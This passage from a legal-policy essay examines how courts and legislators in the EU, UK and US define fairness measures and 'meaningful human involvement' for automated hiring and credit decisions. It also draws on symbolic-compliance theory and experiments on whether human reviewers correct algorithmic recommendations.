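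Every measure except the selection rate also depends on who counts as qualified. Suppose the employer in the example requires a record of punctuality, and that dropping this requirement would raise the number of qualified people in group B from 200 to 400 but leave group A's number unchanged. The tool shortlisted only 200 people from group B, so it would have found at most half of the 400. Qualified applicants from the two groups would no longer be shortlisted at equal rates, even though the software had not changed.

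### Has any tribunal chosen?

None of the tribunals in Bologna, London, Utrecht or San Francisco has ranked these measures. Each used the comparison the claim supplied. The Bologna court did not need any rates, while the Dutch institute compared how many men and women saw an advertisement, which resembles the selection rate. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* required a check without specifying what to measure. The order in *Mobley* refers to unequal footing, and in the example unqualified applicants are on unequal footing but qualified ones are not.

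American courts partly addressed the question before employers used machine learning to hire. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the proper comparison is generally between the people in the jobs at issue and the qualified population in the labour market. An employer could cite this to support using the 80 per cent figures, on which the groups are equal. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the same court had held that a balanced final result was no defence for a test that excluded many Black candidates. A claimant could cite that ruling to support examining the tool's own selection rates. The rulings are compatible, because *Wards Cove* concerns whom to compare and *Teal* concerns which stage of the process to examine, but neither deals with error rates.

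Courts have been more decisive when a system openly used sex to make its predictions more accurate. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that COMPAS assessed men and women differently, because men reoffend more often and ignoring this would make the scores less accurate. It preferred a score that meant the same thing for both sexes. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice preferred equal treatment of individuals and struck down an exception that had let EU insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. The legal questions differed, since Loomis based his challenge on due process rather than discrimination law, but a developer selling in both places would still have to build two products.

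The Wisconsin court treated race more cautiously. It required sentencing reports to warn judges that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS was racially biased, but it did not decide whether it was. ProPublica had published its findings on COMPAS two months before the judgment.

### Leaving the measure to context

Courts have good reasons not to impose one measure of fairness everywhere, because mistakes harm different people in different settings. When police scan a crowd, the main harm is stopping an innocent person, so the chance of a false match for each group matters most. In hiring, the main harm is overlooking someone who could do the job, so the share of qualified applicants shortlisted from each group matters more. A platform that shows job advertisements may know nothing about users' qualifications, in which case it can compare only each group's exposure to the advertisements.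 A statute that required equal selection rates in every case would prohibit the perfect tool in the example, while one that required equal selection rates among the qualified would allow a tool built on a biased definition of "qualified".

A judge can also look at why the groups differ. If group B has fewer qualified members because the job requires a surgical licence, an employer has a strong justification. If it has fewer because past managers unfairly gave its members worse reviews, a measure that treats those reviews as accurate hides the discrimination. A British medical school had this problem in the 1980s, when it trained an admissions program on its staff's earlier decisions. The program disadvantaged women and applicants with an immigrant background, as the staff had.

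Developers, however, have to choose a fairness measure before they know the context. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to its filings, and they cannot all have the same mix of applicants. A developer that equalises selection rates among qualified people may still face a claim based on overall selection rates. If it lowers the pass mark for one group to prevent this, it may breach Title VII's ban on employers using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because hardly any Black firefighters had scored well enough. The city feared a disparate impact claim but lacked strong evidence that it would have lost one.

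Leaving uncertain cases to people still involves a choice about fairness. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a lender that withholds a model's prediction from its staff whenever the model is too uncertain. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives even odds. With a threshold of 0.9, staff would decide without the prediction whenever the predicted chance of repayment was between about 32 and 68 per cent. Models tend to be less certain about groups that appear less often in their training data, so members of those groups would wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer.

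Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions from staff could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act, even though the same threshold applies to everyone. They think showing staff every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones is legally safer, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this leads to better decisions. They also find that most technical methods for reducing bias do not fit neatly with British legal requirements.

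American regulators have become less helpful. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring algorithms but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private claimants like Mobley can still rely on the statutes. The four-fifths guideline is mainly for the agencies that have now withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement, and it never covered age. Some legislators have tried to fill the gap. New York City requires employers to publish selection ratios, and Colorado's 2024 AI law relies on a duty of reasonable care.

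Courts could give developers more guidance while still letting the measure of fairness depend on context. They could expect a developer to choose a measure for each use, record why it fits, and test the tool against it before release, and then ask whether the choice was reasonable given what the developer knew at the time. *Bridges* already requires a public body to investigate, and a judge can check from documents whether it did. For a private developer in the United States, such a record would support a defence of business necessity but would not prevent a claim. In the example, even if the developer had chosen equal chances for qualified applicants, recorded its reasons and met that target exactly, a court that compared all 2,000 applicants would still start from a ratio of 0.4.

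## How legislators and regulators redefine the terms

Legislators can replace the words that courts have to interpret, and regulators with rule-making powers can define them. The UK Parliament put the regulators' phrase about meaningful human involvement into a statute, and California's privacy agency listed what a reviewer must know and do. New York City limited its law on hiring software to tools that dominate the decision. The EU reopened Article 22 of the GDPR while courts were still interpreting it.

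### Britain's definition

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

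In the EU, a company can still argue that any human act takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That argument no longer works in Britain, where human involvement counts only if it is meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, written before the Act, mostly repeats the Working Party's 2017 criteria for meaningful involvement. The Commissioner adds that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and the organisation cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. On this view, the clerk's 43,998 confirmations out of 44,000 would not by themselves make the decisions solely automated, but the lender would need evidence of what the clerk did. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected similar evidence from Uber.

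In June 2025 the Commissioner's office announced plans to update its guidance and to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. British courts must take relevant provisions of a statutory code into account, but they need not do so for ordinary guidance.

Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that there is or is not meaningful human involvement in the cases the regulations describe. They could declare that a reviewer who never opens the file is not meaningfully involved, or that a clerk's click is enough. Either would be much quicker than waiting for a court to decide, but a lender planning its procedures can't know whether ministers will use the power, or in whose favour.

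The Act also reduced the legal consequences of meeting the definition. Under the old Article 22, a British lender needed a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent to automate a refusal. Comparable limits now apply only to decisions that use sensitive data. Controllers can automate other significant decisions on almost any lawful ground, including their own legitimate interests, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

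The lender could therefore automate its refusals openly instead of presenting them as the clerk's decisions. If it automated all 200 daily refusals and one applicant in twenty objected, the same clerk would have ten files a day and 48 minutes for each, enough to read the payslips and telephone the applicant. The other 190 applicants would get no review, although some of them would have had good grounds to object. The uncertainty also moves to the review that follows an objection, because Article 22C does not specify how thorough the "human intervention" must be, although ministers can add requirements.

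### California's conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency tried to say what human involvement consists of. Its regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, or to "substantially replace" it. A business does the latter if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must

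- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision";
- "review and analyze" the output and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision"; and
- "have the authority to make or change the decision based on their analysis".

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny lending and other financial services, housing, education, work or health care. A covered business must notify people before it uses the technology on them, explain on request how the technology reached a result, and let people opt out. It often need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision.

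The clerk has the necessary authority but looks only at the score and has no criteria for interpreting it, so the lender's refusals would be automated. (The rules would not apply to many American lenders anyway, because California's privacy act exempts personal information governed by the federal law on financial privacy.) After the reorganisation, the clerk has twelve minutes, written criteria and the payslips, and would probably meet all the conditions, even if he or she overruled the software in only one file out of 500, because the rate of disagreement is not one of the conditions. European rulings have not settled that case.

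The word "analyze" is still somewhat open-textured. If a second program summarises the payslips and recommends refusal, a clerk who reads only that summary has arguably reviewed just more output, not other information. The lender would reply that the summary contains the relevant facts. But this dispute would be much narrower than one about whether the review was "meaningful", because both sides would be arguing about what the clerk read.

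The agency made the definition more precise partly by narrowing it. Its November 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example because the reviewer uses the output as a key factor. Under the draft, the lender would still have been covered no matter how well it trained its clerk. The agency removed that wording in 2025 after businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected.

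### Decisive weight in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the same ratios used under the four-fifths guideline, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144.

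The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Before enforcement began on 5 July 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase in its rules. An employer's use of a tool's output falls under the law only if the employer

- relies on the output alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

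An employer can calculate in advance whether a tool meets the weight test, and can adjust the weights to avoid it. If a tool's score counts for 34 per cent of a candidate's total and the CV and interview for 33 per cent each, the employer needs an audit. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, it can argue that no audit is required.

A criterion's weight is also a poor guide to its influence. Suppose an employer weights the score at 30 per cent and the CV and interview at 35 per cent each, and marks all three out of 10.

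| | Software score (30%) | CV (35%) | Interview (35%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

Both human assessments favour candidate B, but candidate A gets the job because the software's scores vary more than the recruiters' marks. A claimant could argue that the software's scores overrode the recruiters' assessments. The employer would answer that it only added up the marks, and that the software's scores had the smallest weight.

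*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5 per cent) and notices from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool and do not have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fairly balanced, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

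The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the department.

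An employer that used an unaudited tool for a full year could be fined up to $546,500, because each day is a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one. But publishing a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone planning a discrimination claim. The definition made it easy to publish nothing instead, and employers that did so have had little to fear, because the department relied on complaints and candidates seldom know that a tool has scored them.

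Colorado started from a much wider definition. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, which included output that assisted a decision and could alter it. In New York's terms, a score with a weight of 10 per cent could have been enough. Developers and users of these systems would have owed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before any court had interpreted the standard of care that businesses had spent two years preparing for. The new law is narrower, is due to apply from 1 January 2027, and relies on notices, explanations and human review.

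### The EU reopens Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and technology. It would replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the three cases the article already lists. It would also loosen the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, so that it applies even if a human could have made the decision.

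EDRi, a network of European digital-rights organisations, objected that the first change would turn a prohibition into a permission with conditions. It warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might become a formality (EDRi, 2026). "Allowed only if" and "prohibited unless" cover the same cases, so the rewording alone would not legalise any particular decision. It could still influence judges in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and have less reason to read the conditions of a permission that way.

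The change to the contract exception matters more to the lender. Under the Working Party's guidelines, controllers should consider whether a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose. On a strict reading, a lender that could hire enough clerks to assess every application does not *need* to automate any of them. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could rely on the exception openly even if it could hire those clerks, provided it offered the safeguards in Article 22(3). It would then have little reason to employ someone to confirm refusals. It is unclear what "necessary" would still exclude.

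Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, changed course more than once. Their first compromise text, in February 2026, apparently dropped the changes to Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their removal. In April the Council's Presidency brought back a weaker amendment. According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), the new version kept the right, the prohibition and the wording of the three exceptions. The clarification about contracts moved to recital 38, which would state that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be taken without automation.

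The Council of the EU's draft position of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), still contained the recital. Moving the clarification from the article to a recital weakens it. A lender could cite the recital to support its reading of "necessary", but the Court of Justice does not allow a recital to override the article it explains. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council's general approach of shortening the statute, expanding the recitals and giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had created the need for reform. The criticism is fair for the contract exception. If legislators want lenders to be able to rely on the exception, they can say so in the article, as the Commission did.

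The Omnibus would also affect explanations, because people obtain them through the right of access. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might have used this against an applicant who wanted the logic of a score in order to sue for discrimination. The June draft instead required the controller to demonstrate abusive intent. Examples of abuse include provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation, or offering to withdraw a request for some benefit.

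The member states agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. It differs from the earlier drafts in at least one important way. In April the Presidency deleted a clause that declared the use of personal data for AI to be a legitimate interest, but the Austrian privacy group noyb reports in *AI* (2026) that a version of the clause is back. White's summary of the October position does not mention Article 22, so the June draft shows the governments' position on automated decisions before the summer, but not necessarily their final one.

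The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) describes a draft from its civil liberties committee that would delete several of the Commission's proposals to ease the GDPR. A joint draft with the industry committee followed on 25 June. *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) reports that the joint draft largely preserves the earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. Parliament can negotiate a final text with the Council only after it adopts a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027.

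Neither the Commission's proposal nor the June draft defines human involvement. The words "based solely on automated processing" would stay in Article 22, so the courts would still have to decide whether the clerk's review counts as human involvement.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system.

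These requirements cover what the software enables people to do. A lender's scoring system could meet all of them while the clerk confirms 200 refusals a day, because Article 14 does not require anyone to use the override. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how much time they need or what they should look at.

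The most precise rule in Article 14 concerns systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An inspector can easily count reviewers, but having two doesn't guarantee a meaningful review. Uber also had a two-person rule, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal still found no evidence that the review was more than symbolic in three drivers' cases. The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match has a reason not to look closely.

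Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, including one on human oversight, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard could, for example, require developers to test how many planted errors reviewers find using the software's interface. No court has set a test like that, and developers could run it before selling the software.

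Such a standard would probably help the developer more than the lender's applicants. The presumption covers the design requirements in Article 14, not the lender's duty to assign suitable people under Article 26. A standard can determine what appears on the clerk's screen, but the lender still decides how many files the clerk handles in a day. Courts would also still have a role. In *James Elliott* (2016), a case about building materials, the Court of Justice held that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. If a standard required reviewers to have "sufficient" information, a judge might have to decide what that means.

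The late standards have also delayed the law. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a separate part of the Omnibus package. Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* explains that one aim was to give the industry time to put the necessary standards in place. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June and the Council adopted them on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The duties for systems used in areas such as credit and hiring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

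### Predictability and avoidance

The table shows how each test applies to the two versions of the clerk. New York's law covers hiring, not loans, so its row uses a recruiter who works the same way.

| | Sees only the score | Reads the file, has criteria, rarely disagrees | Easiest way to avoid the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 Act | Probably automated | Unclear | Produce records that look like active review |
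| California | Automated | Probably not automated | Train reviewers and give them the file |
| New York City | Covered | Covered only if the score weighs most or overrules other factors | Give another criterion equal weight |
| EU, GDPR as it stands | Probably automated | Unclear | Produce records that look like active review |
| EU, Council draft of June 2026 | Probably automated, but easier to justify under the contract exception | Unclear | Rely on the contract exception |

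The California and New York tests are the most predictable, because an organisation can apply them using facts it already has. The British definition is less predictable for the reorganised clerk, but it is harder to design around, since a judge can consider what the reviewer actually contributed as well as the paperwork. Hart and Kaplow would have expected this trade-off between rules and standards.

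Avoidance does less harm under California's regulations than under New York's law. To escape California's regulations, a business has to give its reviewers training, authority and the rest of the file, which is much of what a regulator would want anyway. Applicants lose the right to opt out but should get a better review. An employer can escape New York's law just by changing a number in a formula, which does nothing for candidates. A legislator who wants a predictable rule can therefore reduce the harm from avoidance by choosing conditions that help the people affected even when an organisation meets them only to stay outside the law.

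Under California's test, a business can document its reviewers' training and authority, but whether a reviewer analysed a particular file is as hard to prove as it was in Amsterdam. The business is also the first to judge whether its reviewers meet the conditions, as employers are in New York. If it decides they do, it sends no notice, and the applicant may never learn that there was a score to ask about. A duty to register every scoring tool, including those the business considers exempt, would at least let the agency check that judgement.

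Frequent amendments can undo the benefit of a clear text. A lender that redesigns its reviews in 2026 to satisfy the GDPR may find in 2027 that the contract exception allows it to automate openly, or that Parliament has blocked the change. British lenders face a similar risk from ministerial regulations. A company facing this risk has a reason to choose a measure it can reverse cheaply, such as having a clerk countersign refusals, over new software and trained reviewers.

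## What changes in practice after a ruling

If a court accepts a clerk's countersignature as human involvement, the company has no legal reason to change anything else. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts come to accept such procedures in civil rights law. She called the process "legal endogeneity", because organisations help to shape the law that regulates them. Procedures that appear to obey a law without achieving its purpose are called "symbolic compliance".

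### How a procedure comes to count as compliance

Edelman's main example was Title VII, which does not define discrimination. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, sets out the six stages of her theory:

1. Legislators pass a law that is vague or that asks for procedures instead of results.
2. Company lawyers and personnel managers interpret it, mostly as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They introduce policies, training courses and complaints offices, which other companies copy.
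4. Managers apply the law through these structures from day to day, with efficiency and productivity in mind.
5. When employees complain, the company relies on its structures, which discourages some complaints and turns others into arguments about procedure.
6. Judges accept the structures as evidence that the company has obeyed the law.

Hetzler (2018), reviewing Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, divides the last stage into three steps: judges mention a company's procedures, then treat them as relevant, and finally defer to them merely because they exist.

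In 1986 the US Supreme Court suggested that a good complaints procedure might protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment. In 1998 it created a formal defence for employers that take reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the victim unreasonably fails to use the procedure. Dobbin complains in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* that a judge may now ignore evidence of widespread harassment, look for a grievance procedure and "check the box". The defence formally requires more than that, so his complaint is about how judges apply it.

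*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the plaintiff had little power, or when they had to rule on something nobody could observe. It is equally hard to observe whether a clerk really considered a loan application.

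The same thing could happen under Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose consultants read the Amsterdam judgments on Uber and advise lenders to record two sentences of reasons for every refusal. A software vendor then offers a menu of ready-made reasons. Once every lender keeps such records, a judge may accept them without asking whether the reasons influenced any decision. European courts have not clearly reached that point. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave Uber's protocols little weight in three drivers' cases, but Austria's Federal Administrative Court was satisfied that employment advisers had authority to override their system.

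Edelman admits that symbolic procedures sometimes work, but Hetzler objects that Edelman doesn't explain when. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) also argues that market pressures usually, but not always, make management's influence on the law bad for equality. *Let’s Talk* (2019) partly answers Hetzler's objection. It applies the theory to financial regulation and identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. All three apply to "meaningful human involvement". California's list of conditions for reviewers removes some of the ambiguity, but it doesn't measure whether the reviewers correct anything.

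### Privacy law on paper

Waldman applied the theory to privacy law by interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance software. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with one executive's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". He concluded that paper trails were replacing real protection, though in 2020 he thought the shift was incomplete and reversible. The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem, because the GDPR requires proof of compliance, so even a company that protected its customers well would keep a log.

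The evidence that fits the theory least well concerns its first stage. *Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan 2024, first published in 2015) compared corporate privacy management in several countries and found the strongest practices in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to concentrate on compliance processes. Ambiguity may therefore give a conscientious privacy officer room to do more than a detailed rule would require.

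The choice of interviewees may explain part of the result. For an earlier American study, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whom their peers regarded as industry leaders. Waldman interviewed engineers and found that many made privacy decisions ad hoc and put speed first, even where the privacy officers had written demanding policies. According to Jotwell, a journal of reviews, he conducted 125 interviews over four years for a later book and disputed many of Bamberger and Mulligan's more optimistic conclusions. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, introducing TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, accepts many of Waldman's criticisms but still considers many privacy programmes generally good.

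Interviews cannot settle this dispute, because both sides rely on what people say about their own companies. In *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance*, Zac, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) instead observed what companies did after a ruling. In 2020 the Court of Justice had struck down the Privacy Shield, which companies used to send personal data from the EU to the United States. The researchers compared the privacy policies of more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store with the data the apps actually sent abroad. They found discrepancies and calculated that traditional methods may miss over 70 per cent of violations.

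The study did not cover automated decisions. Hidden violations are probably even harder to find there, because an outsider can record the data an app sends but can't watch a clerk read a file.

### What SCHUFA changed

SCHUFA has changed its practices considerably since 2023, but its first big change came before the SCHUFA judgment. In March 2023 it announced that it would delete records of debts discharged through personal insolvency after six months instead of three years. Lawsuits over those records were pending, and an Advocate General had advised the Court of Justice earlier that month that keeping them so long was unlawful. The Court agreed on 7 December 2023, the same day it ruled on credit scores. SCHUFA very probably made this change because of the litigation, but not because of the judgment, which came later.

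In its first response to the ruling on scores, SCHUFA said most of its customers had reported that they treated the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. If that is true, many of its scores fall outside Article 22 and SCHUFA can go on calculating them as before. A lender can make such a statement without changing how it treats applicants.

The most visible change came in March 2026, when SCHUFA introduced a new score from 100 to 999 points. It uses twelve published criteria, such as how long someone has lived at their current address and whether they have failed to pay a bill. People can see how many points they receive for each criterion and add them up themselves. SCHUFA had refused to give OQ such details.

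The judgment probably contributed to the new score, but it is hard to say how much. SCHUFA had already begun a transparency campaign and put a simplified score simulator online in 2022. In February 2024 the German government proposed restrictions on the data that agencies may use for scoring, although the bill lapsed before the 2025 election. *Dun & Bradstreet* followed in February 2025, and the explanation it requires is much easier to give for twelve criteria than for a secret formula. A comparison with credit agencies elsewhere in the EU could help separate these influences, because those agencies are also bound by the two rulings but faced neither the German bill nor the same public criticism. If few of them have simplified their scores, the rulings alone were probably not enough.

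The new score also addresses a different complaint from the one the Court upheld in 2023. People can recalculate the score at home, but it is still automated, and a lender can still refuse everyone below 500 points.

### Do reviewers correct the software?

A ruling may persuade a lender to employ real reviewers with enough time and full authority. Whether applicants then benefit depends on how well people correct the software. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to.

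The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to do as many addition sums as they could in five minutes, and to decide how much of a loan they would pay back. They used the results to train models that predicted both. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and the "fair" models did not. Each professional then picked one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if that person had done more sums or repaid more money. In the summer of 2023, 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's grades, and 477 saw a generic model's grades with a warning that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

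*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, compares the people the professionals chose with those the models recommended. The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones.

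| | Lending: average repayment on 100 points lent | Hiring: average sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the generic model's advice | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the generic model | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Chosen with the fair model's advice | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair model | 114.9 | 61.2 |

In lending, the generic model's recommendations were worth 10.7 points more than the choices of professionals without AI. Professionals who saw those recommendations gained only 0.7 points. The table may exaggerate the models' advantage, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of people.

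Human review did not remove the generic models' bias. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair models, the preference for women disappeared. The generic models favoured men and Germans, and they shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians. The full report is more cautious about gender. It describes the gap between men and women as smaller with either kind of model, and finds that male professionals' choices turned against women, with a weaker effect among female professionals. The professionals' own preferences mattered as much with AI as without it. In later interviews, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

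A court that judged reviewers' independence by how often they depart from the software's output would find these professionals very independent. But their constant disagreements with the software neither improved the results nor reliably prevented discrimination. However, they had only the same six facts about each person as the generic model. A loan officer who can telephone an applicant or read a payslip has a better chance of finding a real mistake.

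### Why a reviewer with full authority may defer

Other experiments have found automation bias, or excessive trust in computers. In a 2012 review of studies, mostly in medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues calculated that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

Expert reviewers catch more of an AI system's errors than novices do, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, which they were free to reject. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

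A loan clerk has further reasons to defer to the automated decision. If the clerk overrules a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender can see who approved the loan. An applicant whose wrong refusal is confirmed goes elsewhere, and nobody learns of the mistake.

Deference can also be sensible. Suppose the software is right about 95 per cent of files and the clerk, working alone, about 80 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 files, the clerk will be right and the software wrong in 40, while the software will be right and the clerk wrong in 190. The clerk is right in only 17 per cent of their disagreements. A clerk who knows this and has no additional information should accept the software's result every time. To be useful, the clerk needs information the software lacks, such as the reason for a missed payment.

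Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) also found no automation bias in their Dutch experiments on public decisions. In a study of 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A further study of 1,345 civil servants did not reproduce that pattern, possibly because it ran soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm against parents claiming childcare benefits.

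The different tasks may explain some of this disagreement. The radiologists were judging difficult images with a system they had reason to think competent, while the personnel and banking professionals were not told whether the models were right. The two groups made opposite mistakes, but neither could reliably tell good advice from bad. Sargeant and colleagues, summarising the research in 2026, report that people trust AI recommendations too much in some cases and too little in others, and that they accept a recommendation more readily when the system explains it, whether or not the recommendation is correct. Giving the clerk an explanation of each score could therefore make the review worse.

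Ben Green had drawn a similar conclusion in a 2022 review of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected, and that the policies gave flawed systems an appearance of safety. Green proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires this. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes developers responsible for keeping reviewers aware of automation bias, although developers cannot control some of its causes, such as how an employer organises the work. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased result would have been.

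### Delay and enforcement

The Court of Justice first ruled on Article 22 in *SCHUFA*, five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. It first ruled on the content of an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*, six years and nine months after the GDPR began to apply. In that time, the clerk who confirms 44,000 refusals a year would have confirmed almost 300,000.

OQ's case took 62 months from her complaint to the Court of Justice's judgment. The data protection commissioner in Hesse took 20 months to reject the complaint, the Wiesbaden court took another 16 to refer its questions, and the Court of Justice took 26 to answer them. She would therefore have waited years even if the Court of Justice had answered much faster.

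A system may no longer be in use by the time a court rules on it, as happened with Austria's jobseeker algorithm and Deliveroo's booking system. The ruling can still compensate people or deter others, but there is no longer a working system to correct.

Hoofnagle and colleagues predicted some of this in 2019. They expected large companies to assume that regulators would pursue them whether or not they fully complied, and so to adopt "superficially acceptable practices" and then enter a long dispute with the regulators. The longer that dispute lasts, the more a company can gain from a weak procedure before anyone tests it.

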